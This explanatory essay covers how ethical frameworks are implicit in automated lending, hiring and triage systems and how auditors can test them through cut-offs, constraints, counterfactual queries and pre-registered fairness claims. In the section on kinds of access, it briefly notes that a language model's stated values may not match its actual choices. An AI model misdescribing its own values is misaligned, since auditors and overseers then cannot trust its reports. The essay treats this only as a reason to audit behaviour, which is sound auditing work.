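# Which ethical frameworks are implicit in automated decisions about loans, hiring and medical treatment, and how to audit them

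## Four ethical frameworks and the parts of an automated decision

An automated decision system is software that uses information about a person to make a decision about them, or to recommend one that staff can accept or override. Banks use such systems to approve or refuse loans, employers use them to sort job applications, and hospitals use them to judge how urgently a patient needs attention or which treatment to offer. The loan applicant, job applicant or patient is the *decision subject*. The bank, employer or hospital is the *deployer*.

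Developers of these systems have to settle questions that are partly ethical, such as how bad it is to refuse a loan to someone who would have repaid it, or whether a bank may use an applicant's postcode if doing so improves its predictions. Their answers are usually implicit in a formula, a threshold or the omission of a field from a form, rather than written down as ethics. An auditor of ethical frameworks tries to recover those answers and compare them with the values that the deployer or the law has declared. Whether software can hold an ethical position is a separate question. Before starting, the auditor needs to know what the main frameworks claim and which parts of a decision can involve an ethical choice.

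### Four frameworks

People can agree on what to do for different reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) gives the example of someone who obviously needs help. A utilitarian would help because helping produces the most well-being, a deontologist because a moral rule such as "do unto others" requires it, and a virtue ethicist because helping is charitable. A care ethicist would also help, but would start from the person in need and the helper's relationship to them. Their answers differ in harder cases, which are common in lending, hiring and medicine.

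Utilitarianism took its classic form in the work of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick. On the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, an act is right if the total good it does for everyone, minus the total bad, is greater than for any other act open to the agent. Written as a sum, the agent should choose the act $a$ with the largest

$$W(a) = u_1(a) + u_2(a) + \dots + u_n(a),$$

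where $u_i(a)$ is the effect of the act on the welfare of person $i$. Everyone enters the sum with the same *welfare weight*: a gain to one person counts exactly as much as an equal gain to another. The slogan "the greatest happiness for the greatest number" gets this wrong. A lending rule that gives 90 people 10 units of welfare each and takes 200 units from each of 10 others benefits the majority, but the total is 900 − 2,000 = −1,100, and a utilitarian would reject it if leaving things alone were an option.

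The same encyclopedia entry breaks classic utilitarianism into eleven claims, most of them logically independent, and an auditor should distinguish between them. A program that picks the loans with the highest expected profit looks only at consequences and maximises something. But it counts consequences for the bank alone, so it fails the requirements to consider everyone and to consider them equally. A utilitarian loan officer would lend when lending had a greater expected benefit than refusing, counting the borrower, the bank and everyone else. A utilitarian recruiter would count the applicants' interests along with the firm's. A utilitarian doctor would use scarce hours and beds where they improve health the most.

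Deontologists judge a choice by something other than its outcome. In the most familiar versions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), some choices are wrong however good their effects. The standard example is a surgeon who could save five patients dying of organ failure by killing one healthy patient for their organs. Four more people would be alive, but the universal reaction is condemnation. Some deontologists explain this by saying that each of us is responsible for our own acts. Others appeal to rights, above all the right not to have one's body, labour or talents used without consent. Both explanations lead to a *constraint*, a rule that forbids certain decisions however good the expected results. A loan officer must not mislead an applicant, even into a loan that would benefit them. A recruiter must not reject anyone for their race, even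 where prejudiced customers make that profitable. A doctor must not operate on a competent patient who has refused.

Keeping a constraint is different from minimising breaches of it. A strict deontologist holds that a person must not lie, even to stop two other people from lying. Critics find this paradoxical, because if lies are wrong, fewer of them should be better. One common reply is that each person's duty covers their own acts, not the world's total. In software, a developer imposes a constraint in the deontologist's sense only by ruling out a kind of decision entirely, because a system that penalises the decision can still make it when other gains outweigh the penalty.

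Virtue ethics, whose founders include Plato and Aristotle in the West and Confucius and Mencius in the East, puts character first. A virtue is a settled disposition to notice, value and do certain things for the right reasons, so a trader who gives correct change only for fear of getting caught is not honest. Virtuous people also need practical wisdom, the ability to see which features of a situation matter most. A loan officer with both would be candid and would know when an unusual file deserves a second look. A recruiter would recognise ability in an unusual career, and a doctor would know how to tell a frightened patient the truth. Virtue is hard to audit because it depends on people's reasons, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it reckless to credit someone with a virtue after one act, or even a series of similar acts, without knowing the reasons behind them. An auditor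 can instead assess the people behind a program rather than the program itself. Catapang (2026), in *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, treats developers and their organisations as the bearers of virtues such as honesty about what a model can do.

Care ethics began in the 1980s with the work of the psychologist Carol Gilligan and the philosopher Nel Noddings. In *Care and Justice in the Global Context*, the philosopher Virginia Held (2004) treats care as meeting the needs of those who depend on us. She argues that the older theories describe independent individuals dealing with one another as equals, whereas much of moral life involves unequal power and relationships that nobody chose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* summarises the political theorist Joan Tronto's four elements of care: attentiveness to need, responsibility for meeting it, competence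 in doing so, and responsiveness to the recipient's point of view. A loan officer guided by care would find out why an applicant missed payments and what they can now manage. A recruiter would ask what an applicant with a disability needs to show their ability, and a doctor would fit the treatment to the individual patient's life.

Critics call care ethics ambiguous and parochial, and its defenders concede some points. The philosopher Stephanie Collins argues in *Care Ethics* that good deliberation includes sympathy and attention to concrete particulars, but that principles sometimes rightly overrule sympathy, as when nurses divide their time among patients. Held gives justice priority in law. Because the law governs much of lending and hiring, a care ethicist need not object to every general rule in those fields, only to a process that leaves no room for anything else.

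### Principlism in medicine

Medicine has its own working mixture of ethical frameworks, called principlism. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set it out in 1979 in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, which reached its eighth edition in 2019, and they were still defending it against critics in *Common Morality Principles in Biomedical Ethics* (Childress and Beauchamp, 2021). *Unexpected Complications of Novel Deep Brain Stimulation Treatments* describes its four principles as a clinician's duties. Nonmaleficence means doing the patient no harm, and beneficence means acting in the patient's best interests. Respect for autonomy means following the patient's expressed preferences. Justice means acting fairly, with the wider population of patients in view.

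Each principle has a rough precedent in earlier moral philosophy. *Compassionate Principlism* (Braus, 2024) follows earlier critics in tracing beneficence to utilitarianism, autonomy to Immanuel Kant's deontology, justice to John Rawls's theory of justice, and nonmaleficence to Mill's principle against harming others. The principles have no fixed ranking. Clinicians first *specify* them, turning "respect autonomy" into a usable rule such as "follow the advance directive of a patient who can no longer decide". Where two principles still conflict, clinicians *balance* them in the particular case. In Beauchamp and Childress's example, a physician has promised to take her son to the library, but a patient needs her to stay late. She considers how urgent each need is and whether a colleague could step in, and she stays if the patient is likely to die without her.

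Critics object that the four principles come from theories that contradict one another, so principlism doesn't determine the answer when the principles clash, and whoever balances them brings in outside values. Some early readers wanted autonomy to take priority, but others objected that this would export an Anglo-American preference to cultures that put more weight on family and community. The physician and ethicist Raanan Gillon regards the missing ranking as an advantage, for much the same reason. He may well be right for a clinician at the bedside, but developers of software that has to return an answer in every case must build in some way of resolving the conflicts, if only by default. A hospital's commitment to all four principles therefore doesn't settle what its software should do when they conflict.

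### One loan, from data to score

Suppose someone asks a bank for a loan of $10,000. The bank starts with data on income, existing debts and past repayments. Its records probably show that the applicant missed two payments last year, but not that she was in hospital at the time. Later steps in the process cannot take account of a fact missing from the file unless a person adds it.

The bank most wants to know whether she will repay, but it cannot observe that yet. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (2026) describes the usual solution, a model that predicts the outcome from what is known at the time. The model estimates $E[Y \mid X]$, the expected outcome $Y$ for someone with attributes $X$. A model's *target variable* is the quantity that developers build it to predict or maximise.

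Choosing what to predict takes more judgement than it appears to. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) draws on the legal scholarship of Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst to contrast spam filtering, where people roughly agree on which messages are spam, with hiring, where an employer has to decide what a "good employee" is. If poorer staff live further from the city centre, an employer that defines good employees as punctual ones will rate those staff lower because of their commute. Our bank faces a similar choice. If it predicts default, it has to decide whether a 30-day delay counts or only a 90-day one. If it predicts profit instead, a borrower who often pays late and incurs fees could look attractive.

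Suppose the bank chooses to predict default within two years. Its model compares the applicant's record with those of past borrowers and returns a score, here an 8% chance of default.

### The cut-off and the two kinds of error

To turn a score into a decision, a bank needs a *cut-off*, the score that separates approval from refusal. Wherever the bank sets it, it will wrongly refuse some people who would have repaid and wrongly approve some who then default. An employer likewise rejects some applicants who would have done the job well and advances others who cannot do it. In medicine the errors are missed illness and needless treatment, and choosing a cut-off often means weighing beneficence against nonmaleficence. Statisticians call the two kinds of error false positives and false negatives, but which is which depends on whether the model predicts default or repayment, so plain names such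 as "wrongful refusal" are safer.

Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of error and increases the other. If a wrong approval costs $c_A$ and a wrong refusal costs $c_R$, the rule with the lowest expected cost is to approve whenever the probability of default $p$ satisfies

$$p \le \frac{c_R}{c_A + c_R}.$$

If the bank loses $6,000 on a default and forgoes $600 by refusing a good borrower, the cut-off is 600/6,600, or about 9.1%, and our applicant gets her loan. This cut-off reflects only the bank's costs. If the bank also counted $600 of benefit to a borrower who repays and $1,000 of harm to one who defaults, the cut-off would rise to 1,200/8,200, or about 14.6%, and some people it now refuses would qualify.

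*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the choice between offering a donated kidney in the normal sequence and routing it out of sequence. The paper sets the penalty for wrongly keeping a kidney in sequence at 1 and the penalty for wrongly taking it out at $\beta$, which gives a cut-off of $1/(1+\beta)$. Its main results use $\beta = 0.5$, so a kidney stays in sequence only if the model's estimated probability that it belongs there is at least two-thirds. As $\beta$ rises from 0.1 to 9, the range the paper tests, the cut-off falls from 91% to 10%, even if the model's predictions stay the same.

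Some cut-offs are set without comparing how bad each kind of error is. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) describes how a hospital may require a test to catch at least a certain share of ill patients, or an organisation may match the cut-off to its capacity. If a recruiter has twenty interview slots and takes the twenty highest scores, the twentieth applicant's score reflects the number of slots, not how much the recruiter minds rejecting a good candidate.

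A bank can also detect wrong approvals more easily than wrong refusals. It sees which borrowers default, but it rarely learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

### Constraints, reasons, review and appeal

Some rules apply whatever the model's score. *AI Assisted Workflow Optimization and Automation* (2026) describes a payments system in three layers, with legal rules at the top, company policy below them and the model's score at the bottom. If a customer matches a sanctions list, the system rejects the transaction even if the model scores it as safe. When too many harmless payments trigger alarms, staff may adjust the model's cut-off but not the legal rules. They may also adjust how closely a name must resemble one on the sanctions list to count as a match, which changes which transactions the system blocks even though the ban itself stays fixed.

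Developers can treat fairness as one goal to weigh against others or as a fixed limit, a distinction that also separates deontologists from their critics. According to *Fairness in Agreement With European Values* (Bringas Colmenarejo, Nannini and colleagues, 2022), developers can reduce bias during training by changing the objective that the model maximises or by imposing a separate fairness constraint. If they change the objective, enough extra profit can outweigh some unfairness, depending on how heavily they penalise it, whereas a strict constraint does not allow that trade-off.

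If the bank refuses an application, it may give reasons. The payments system records the rule it applied, the piece of evidence it used and the version number. This record is useful to an auditor, but a customer would learn very little from it. An applicant needs to know what counted against her and whether she can change it.

A loan officer may then review the case, particularly if the score is close to the cut-off. This is the natural stage for practical wisdom, if the officer has the time and authority to override the score. On appeal, the applicant can finally mention the hospital stay. This stage gives the clearest opportunity for Tronto's responsiveness, though many people with good grounds to appeal will presumably never do so.

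### Language models

A conventional scoring model learns from past cases to predict one target variable, and has a numerical cut-off that someone in the organisation can look up. Deployers can also give the whole file to a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce text, and ask for a written recommendation. According to Catapang, developers build such a model in three stages. They pretrain it on general material, fine-tune it on selected or task-specific data, and then align it, commonly by training it towards answers that human raters prefer. Alignment builds in the values of the raters and of the company that instructs them. The deployer then adds its own instructions. None of these stages has to involve a target variable for lending or any record of who repaid.

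*AgentFairBench* (2026) tests such systems for discrimination by giving a model a candidate profile, a loan application or a summary of a patient's symptoms and history. The model returns a yes-or-no decision and a finer grade: a quality score from 0 to 100 for the candidate, one of five interest-rate tiers for the borrower, or an urgency score from 1 to 5 for the patient. The test includes the finer grade because equal approval rates can hide unequal treatment, as when a qualified borrower gets the loan at a higher interest rate than she should.

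Unlike a scoring model with fixed fields, a language model can take in a letter about a hospital stay, and it will readily write out reasons for its decisions. But unless the deployer asks it for a score and applies a threshold, the auditor has no cut-off to look up and must infer one from many decisions.

### Where each framework tends to show

Researchers who match frameworks to the parts of a system do not fully agree. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues find a utilitarian motive behind most objective functions, the formulas that models maximise in training. Catapang places consequences mainly in the monitoring of a system after release, duties in data collection and alignment, and virtue in every stage. That scheme omits care ethics. The matches below are for a single decision and indicate where to look first. Any part can reflect a different framework from the one listed. For example,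 a bank could set its cut-off by a fixed rule of equal treatment, or offer appeals only because they reduce its losses.

| Part of the decision | What the bank settles there | Framework that most often shows |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Which facts it may collect and use, and which it never asks for | Deontology (privacy and consent); care ethics where personal circumstances matter |
| Target variable | What counts as a good result, and for whom | Utilitarianism, or a narrower maximising of the bank's own good |
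| Score | How likely that result is for this applicant | Utilitarianism (expected consequences); virtue ethics if the bank treats the score as a measure of character |
| Cut-off | How many wrong refusals it accepts to avoid one wrong approval | Utilitarianism |
| Constraints | What it will not do at any profit | Deontology |
| Reasons given | What explanation it owes the applicant | Deontology; virtue ethics where honesty is the concern |
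| Human review | When an officer may depart from the score | Virtue ethics (practical wisdom) |
| Appeal | Whether the applicant's own account can change the result | Care ethics; deontology where appeal is a right |

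## What counts as evidence that a system follows a framework

A bank may declare that it treats every applicant with equal respect, buy a model built for that purpose, and still refuse more applicants who would have repaid from one group than from another. The declaration is evidence of what the bank intends, the model's design is evidence of how it tried to achieve that, and the refusals are evidence of what happened. An auditor who confuses these will credit the bank for its intentions or blame the design for results caused by chance.

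### Intended, embodied and realised values

In 2020 the philosopher Ibo van de Poel distinguished three kinds of value. *Intended* values are those the designers aim at, and *realised* values are those that actually result from use. An *embodied* value is one that people promote or respect by using a thing properly, because someone designed it for that purpose. A sea dike embodies safety because engineers built it to hold back floods and it does. A badly designed pacemaker does not embody well-being, even though its makers meant it to. A bread knife can kill, but it does not embody killing because nobody designed it for that.

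Van de Poel focuses on embodied values because designers' intentions and a system's results can both mislead. Designers can have good intentions and still produce a design that defeats them. Results depend on luck and misuse as well as design, so a single fatal crash does not show that a self-driving car is unsafe. The distinction also affects the remedy. If a bank's appeal process works when staff follow it, but its branches are too busy to do so, the bank needs to change its practice. It needs to change the appeal form if the form has no space for an explanation.

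Van de Poel counts staff and rules, as well as software, as parts of an AI system. For the system to embody a value, he requires only that some parts were designed for that value and that the system promotes it because of them. A lender's system can therefore embody a concern for applicants' circumstances through its appeal rule, even if its scoring model has no data on them. But a model that keeps learning may stop promoting a value its designers built in, which van de Poel calls *disembodying*, so a finding about such a system needs a date and a version number.

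This account has more difficulty with values that nobody intended. In a 2019 study, Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker found that a social network showed a gender-neutral advertisement for science and engineering jobs to fewer women than men. The network auctioned its advertising slots, and younger women cost more to reach because companies selling products prize them as an audience. Nobody had set out to hide the jobs from women. Van de Poel discusses a similar case, a recommender system that unintentionally contributes to filter bubbles. His reasoning there implies that the advertising system fails to embody equal treatment rather than embodying discrimination, and that its designers have a duty to redesign it once the pattern is clear.

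That seems right for assigning blame, but it is awkward for an audit, because a scoring model contains many commitments that nobody chose. A developer who accepts a default cut-off of 50% has treated the two kinds of error as equally bad, probably without thinking about it. One solution, which van de Poel associates with the philosopher Michael Klenk, is to drop the reference to intentions. Van de Poel objects that the bread knife would then embody killing, and that artefacts in general would embody far too many values. An auditor can avoid this by keeping the requirement of proper use. Killing is not a proper use of a bread knife, whereas the network was running its auction as designed. For an auditor's purposes, then, an *embodied position* is the ethical commitment that a system's design and behaviour support, whatever its makers say about it. The auditor should report separately on whether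 anyone intended that commitment.

### Whether systems can hold values at all

Some critics reject the idea that values can be embedded in software. They favour *co-production*, the view that technology and social values shape each other, and that people attribute values to a system because of what it does among them. The network's bias against women came from its code together with the advertisers' spending, though nothing in the code represented that bias. People called it bias because they care who hears about jobs. The critics' other example is Iron Dome, Israel's anti-missile system. If attackers find a tactic that gets missiles through, the code is unchanged, so it would be odd to say that it no longer contains the value of defending Israeli lives. Hamas may also associate different values with the same system.

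Van de Poel can answer the missile case, because on his account a system can embody a value that it fails to realise in unusual conditions. His view is also closer to his critics' than it sounds, because he too counts people and rules as part of the system. But the critics are right that the same code can amount to different ethical positions in different places. A rule that rewards years at one address may do little harm in a settled town but a lot in a city with many recent immigrants. An auditor should therefore examine a particular deployment, with its own staff, rules and applicants, rather than certify a model on its own.

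A blunter objection is that only people have ethical positions. Van de Poel accepts most of this. He holds that people have values, that artefacts can only embody them, and that software has neither intentions nor moral agency. An auditor can accept this too. When people call a tax schedule progressive, they mean that its rates rise with income, not that the schedule holds a view about inequality, and they can ask a government to defend those rates. A finding about a loan system is the same sort of claim, and the people who built, bought or run the system remain responsible for what it does. The objection has more force for virtue, which depends on a person's reasons, so an auditor can report that a system favours applicants who show honesty but not that the system itself is honest.

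### Why the same decisions fit several theories

Even if everyone agreed about what embodiment is, the main obstacle would remain, which is that philosophers can rewrite many duty-based theories as forms of *consequentialism*, the family of theories, including utilitarianism, that judge acts by their outcomes. This is called *consequentialising*. James Dreier described the method in 1993: take whatever features of an act the theory treats as relevant, and count them among its consequences. If lying is wrong, "a lie has been told" becomes a bad outcome. An absolute ban needs a stronger version, in which each person assigns infinite disvalue to their own lies, as Schroeder (2017) puts it in *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*. Portmore (2007) argues in *Consequentializing moral theories* that the method works for any plausible non-consequentialist theory.

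In software the rewriting can take a single line. Suppose a lender's program chooses the action $a$ with the highest

$$V(a) = \text{profit}(a) - \lambda\, b(a),$$

where $b(a)$ is 1 if the action misleads the applicant and 0 if it doesn't, and $\lambda$ is a penalty. If misleading an applicant could never gain the lender more than $600, and $\lambda$ is $10,000, the program will never mislead anyone. It will make exactly the same decisions as a program that rules out misleading actions and then maximises profit. An auditor who has only the decisions cannot tell which program the lender is running.

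Design documents can mislead too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, Seth Lazar rewrites his own duty-based theory as a form of maximising so that he can apply decision theory when information is imperfect. Developers may also choose this form for practical reasons, since training a model usually means maximising or minimising something. An objective function in a design document is therefore weak evidence of utilitarianism by itself, even if Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues are right that most objective functions have a utilitarian motive.

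Duties that people owe individually need an extra step, which Baumann explains with promises in *Going Algorithmic*. Suppose a loan officer could break her promise to a customer so that a colleague could keep two of his. On many duty-based theories, she should keep her own. Giving her promise a higher value than his two doesn't capture this, because on the same theories he should keep his own promise if their positions are reversed. Whoever rewrites the theory has to rank outcomes separately for each person, so that keeping one's own promise is better relative to that person.

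The rewriting also works in the other direction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a Kantian could reach all of a utilitarian's verdicts by holding that an act respects humanity if and only if it produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Baumann discusses a cruder method, suggested by Benjamin Sachs, of writing a list of dos and don'ts with one entry for every verdict. A bank could restate its 9.1% cut-off as a duty to approve everyone whose risk of default is no higher than that, without changing any decisions.

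In *Consequentialize This*, Brown (2011) argues that the rewriting has limits. He defines consequentialism as the claim that there is exactly one ranking of outcomes, the same for everyone, and that the right acts are always those at the top. No such ranking can reproduce the loan officer's duty to keep her own promise. Brown does not accept the separate rankings as a solution, because they give each person a different good to maximise instead of one that everyone shares. Moral dilemmas, in which every option is wrong, are also hard to rewrite, since any finite set of ranked options has at least one at the top. A lender with absolute duties to tell applicants why it refused them and to keep fraud investigations secret could face such a dilemma.

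Brown's third group consists of theories on which the choice between two options can depend on what else is available. One of his examples is a rule that allows any option producing at least 80% as much well-being as the best one. Applied to loan offers, with Brown's numbers, it gives these results:

| Well-being from each available offer | Offers the rule allows |
|---|---|
| 120, 100, 80 | 120, 100 |
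| 100, 80, 60 | 100, 80 |

The offer worth 80 is wrong in the first row and acceptable in the second, although the offer worth 100 is available in both. No fixed ranking of the offers gives both results. An auditor can look for this pattern in a system's decisions. If the system sometimes makes the 100 offer but never the 80 offer in the first situation, and sometimes makes the 80 offer in the second, it isn't maximising a fixed ranking of those offers.

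Dreier defends consequentialising by saying that theories with dilemmas are implausible anyway, and other defenders allow circular rankings. *What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List 2017) shows that anyone can rescue the method by describing each option so fully that it never occurs in more than one situation. But the resulting ranking only repeats the verdicts and explains nothing.

Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Dreier thinks the rewritten theory and the original are the same view in different notation, like a temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. His opponents think it matters what makes an act right, and not only which acts are right. An auditor doesn't have to settle this. Dietrich and List describe a moral theory by specifying which properties of the options matter in a given situation and how those properties weigh against one another. A very large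 class of theories fits this format, including some that Brown's single ranking excludes. Dietrich and List acknowledge that the same verdicts can still fit more than one such description, but an auditor can at least vary the properties and see whether the verdicts change.

### Four questions about one loan

The practical approach is therefore to look for patterns of response first and assign framework labels later. In the earlier example of the $10,000 loan, the applicant has an 8% chance of default and the bank's cut-off is 9.1%. Suppose the auditor can submit altered versions of her case.

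An auditor can test whether a system treats a rule as a constraint by raising the stakes while keeping the breach the same. For example, a data broker might sell pharmacy records that applicants have not agreed to share, and the bank's system might decide whether to buy them. The records would save the bank an expected $50 on this loan, $1,000 on a similar loan of $200,000, and $10,000 on one of $2 million. A system that never buys them behaves as if consent were a constraint. If it buys them only for the largest loan, it is trading consent against money and treating a breach as a loss of between $1,000 and $10,000. The auditor also needs a control in which the applicants have consented, because a system that never buys anyone's records would pass the test without any regard for consent. Even if the system passes both tests, the result holds only up to the highest stakes tested, since a system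 that treated a breach as a $1 million loss would make the same decisions.

An auditor can test whether a decision depends on a protected feature by changing only that feature, for example by resubmitting a loan file with "male" in place of "female". An identical decision could mean that the bank has ruled out treating men and women differently, or that sex doesn't help it predict default. Equal treatment is stronger evidence of a constraint when it costs the bank money. Suppose that men with this record default 10% of the time and women 8%. A bank that used sex to maximise profit would refuse the man and approve the woman. If it scores them together at 9% and approves both, it loses an expected $60 on each such man, because a 10% risk of losing $6,000 outweighs a 90% chance of earning $600. Approving both is therefore good evidence that the bank follows a constraint, whether out of conviction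 or because the law requires it.

An auditor can test whether evidence of character matters when predicted results do not change by comparing two files with the same debts and the same 8% predicted risk of default. In one, the applicant told the bank that it had understated her debts. In the other, the bank found the mistake itself. If the first applicant gets a lower interest rate, the system is rewarding honesty for some reason other than the risk of default. The predicted risk has to be the same because honest people may repay more often, which would give lenders a commercial reason to value honesty. A lower rate would show that the system judges the applicant's character, but would be very little evidence of the bank's own character.

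The last test is whether the decision changes when the person states a need or a wish. Our applicant mentions her hospital stay and asks to start repaying in two months, when she will be back at work. A system that grants the delay, or passes her request to an officer who can, is responding to her. But a utilitarian would also grant it if the delay spared her hardship at little cost. To tell these explanations apart, the auditor can compare two applicants with the same need and the same cost to the bank, one who asks for a later start and one who asks for smaller payments at first. If each gets what she asked for, even where the other arrangement would have helped her as much, then her stated wish is affecting the result. This fits care ethics, though it also fits a duty to respect people's choices.

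Suppose the bank's system never buys records without consent, scores men and women together, gives no credit for honesty and ignores the request for a delay. The auditor can report that it maximises profit within two constraints, at least over the range tested, and that the tests found no sign that character or stated wishes affect its decisions. Shortening this to "deontological" or "utilitarian" would be misleading, while the longer description remains accurate even if a philosopher reformulates the theory behind it.

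### What each kind of access allows

Design documents are the best evidence of what the developers intended. They are often the only way to tell a strict constraint from a very large penalty, because the two look different in the code even when they produce the same decisions. An auditor can also use them to check whether the system has a field for an applicant's explanation and what cost someone entered for each kind of error. But documents can't establish that the design works, as the pacemaker example shows, or that staff follow the documented procedure.

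Logged decisions with outcomes are evidence of realised values. They cover real applicants and, if the logs are complete, include loan officers' overrides as well as the model's scores. With enough cases, an auditor can compare default rates among approved borrowers with similar scores. But the auditor can't choose the cases. The logs rarely contain two applicants who differ only in sex, they may contain no case where a rule conflicted with a large profit, and they include repayment records only for approved loans.

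An auditor who can query the system freely can build exactly the cases that the logs lack, so this kind of access suits all four questions best. For the question about character, though, the auditor needs to see the scores as well as the decisions to hold the predicted result fixed. Queries don't show who later repaid, and they miss human review unless staff also review the test cases. With a language model, the auditor should look at its choices, because its descriptions of its values may not match them.

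An embodied position involves both design and behaviour, so the strongest case combines documents with queries, and uses logs to check that the tested behaviour also occurs in practice. Auditors often won't get all three, and must then make a narrower claim. If a bank provides only its logs, and the bank never had a chance to profit from breaching consent, the auditor can report that no breach occurred but not that the bank would have refused to commit one.

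## Turning stated social priorities into claims that can be tested

Suppose a bank's website promises "we lend fairly". An auditor finds that the bank's model wrongly flags 17% of the good borrowers in one group as likely defaulters, but only 4% of those in another. The bank replies that its flags are equally reliable for both groups, because 60% of the people flagged in each would default. Both statements can be true of the same model, and the promise doesn't specify which measure of fairness the bank should meet.

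A *stated priority* is a value or ranking of values that a law, public body, company or public consultation has declared. Before an auditor can compare a system with a stated priority, someone has to rewrite the priority as a claim that could turn out to be false. They should do this before anyone sees the results.

### Why the standard comes first

Anyone who picks a fairness measure after seeing the results can usually get the answer they want, whether they are a bank that wants to pass or a hostile auditor who wants the bank to fail. *Formalising trade-offs beyond algorithmic fairness* (Lee, Floridi and Singh, 2021) lists ten measures that researchers use, from equal approval rates to a requirement that each person's prediction would be the same if they were of another race. Software toolkits for checking fairness can produce conflicting results for the same model.

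The more comparisons an auditor makes, the more likely it is that some will show a gap by chance. Testing five measures on four pairs of groups and three loan products takes 60 comparisons. If each has a 5% chance of showing a gap through luck alone, the auditor should expect about three false findings. To guard against this problem, medical researchers register the main outcome of a trial before it starts.

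The terms of a claim also need to be defined in advance. Lee, Floridi and Singh first use "false positive" for a good borrower whom the model expects to default, and later for an approved loan that the borrower failed to repay. A bank that promised to keep false positives low could therefore mean either that it will refuse fewer good borrowers or that it will make fewer bad loans.

### Where standards come from

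Some laws are precise enough to test as written. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau implements it through Regulation B. Under the bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a statistically sound scoring system may consider an applicant's age but may not count old age against them, and it may not use race, sex or any other protected characteristic as a variable. If raising only the age on a file to 70 lowers the score, the system has probably broken the rule.

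European law leaves more to judgement. It prohibits indirect discrimination, in which a neutral criterion puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the criterion is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues describe this prohibition as closer to a standard than to a rule. The prohibition doesn't specify how large the disadvantage has to be, so an auditor has to propose a threshold and defend it.

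Professional codes have a similar gap. Medicine's four principles do not specify how many unnecessary scans a hospital should accept to catch one more stroke. Company policies are often even vaguer, but they can require more than the law does, and the auditor can ask the people who wrote them what they meant. Public consultations can show how people would trade one aim against another, if the organisers ask about trade-offs and use the answers.

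### The four parts of a testable claim

A testable claim specifies a population, a measure, a tolerance and a ranking against other aims. Our bank might replace "we lend fairly" with this:

> Among people who apply online for an unsecured loan of up to $25,000 in the first half of 2027, and who would repay it, we will approve women at a rate no more than 3 percentage points below the rate for men. We will give up to 2% of expected profit to achieve this, but we will not use an applicant's sex as an input.

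The *population* here is applicants who would repay. It excludes women who never applied because they didn't see the bank's advertisements, so the bank could keep this promise while advertising mainly to men. Because the bank has no repayment records for the people it refused, it would have to estimate how many of them would have repaid, perhaps by approving a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse and accepting some defaults. A claim that depends on unobserved outcomes should include the method for estimating them.

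The *measure* is the difference between two approval rates. The *tolerance* is 3 points, and checking it requires enough data. Suppose the bank approves 90% of good male borrowers and 88% of good female borrowers. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −0.7 to 4.7 points, which includes both no gap and a gap above the tolerance. With 10,000 in each group, it runs from about 1.1 to 2.9 points, within the tolerance. The bank should also state who bears the burden of proof. In the smaller sample, the bank passes if the auditor has to show that the gap exceeds 3 points, and fails if the bank has to show that it doesn't.

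The word "fairly" does not determine whether the tolerance should be 1 point or 3. Some fields have official figures. US hiring guidelines from 1978 treated a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it was below four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. New York City's hiring audits report a similar ratio but have no pass mark.

The *ranking* covers what happens when aims conflict. In the bank's claim, profit gives way to equal approval up to a limit, and equal approval gives way to the ban on using sex. Hiring and medical claims can take the same form, as in these invented examples:

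| Stated priority | Population | Measure | Tolerance | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We hire on merit" | Applicants who meet the written requirements for a warehouse job | Gap in interview rates between people with and without a career break | 5 points | Above speed of hiring, below safety qualifications |
| "The sickest come first" | Adults arriving at an emergency department | Share of those later moved to intensive care who waited over 30 minutes for a doctor | 2% | Above average waiting time |

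The hospital's claim covers less than its slogan, because some very sick patients never reach intensive care. Every measure leaves something out, but if the hospital writes its measure down, critics can identify what is missing and argue for a better one.

### Two procedures for writing the claims

Lee, Floridi and Singh propose a procedure based on what they call *Key Ethics Indicators*, after the performance indicators that companies use for business goals. It has six steps:

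1. Define success in ethical terms, including the harm from each kind of error and any rights at stake.
2. Identify the inequalities that affect the outcome, such as inherited wealth or discrimination by employers, and decide which may influence the decision.
3. Look for biases that the data or the model adds.
4. Choose remedies, which need not be technical. A lender with few applicants from minority neighbourhoods may need to change its marketing.
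5. Turn the aims into numbers, build several models and calculate how each performs.
6. Select the model that best fits the decision-maker's priorities.

For lending, the suggested aims are accurate assessment of what borrowers can afford, wider access to credit for disadvantaged people, and privacy. For hiring, the suggested measures are annual reviews for performance and staff turnover for satisfaction. Turnover is a rough guide, since people also stay in jobs they dislike because they need the money.

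Their worked example comes from a 2020 study in which Lee and Floridi compared five models for US mortgage lending on two indicators, the total expected value of loans and the refusal rate for Black applicants. A random forest did better than naive Bayes on both, so a lender with only these two aims could discard naive Bayes without deciding which aim mattered more. The choice between a decision tree and logistic regression was harder. The tree allowed $15.6 million more lending, equal to 103 median-value loans, but its refusal rate for Black applicants was 3.8 percentage points higher.

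A lender that chooses logistic regression here gives up about $4.1 million of lending for each percentage point. If these are its only two aims, it must value a point at about $4.1 million or more, while a lender that chooses the tree must value it at about that much or less. The procedure is weak as an audit because the lender sees the results in step 5 before it applies its priorities in step 6. It could pick the model it already preferred and describe its priorities to match. Recording beforehand how much lending it would give up per point prevents this. A lender that had committed to giving up at most $3 million per point would have to choose the tree.

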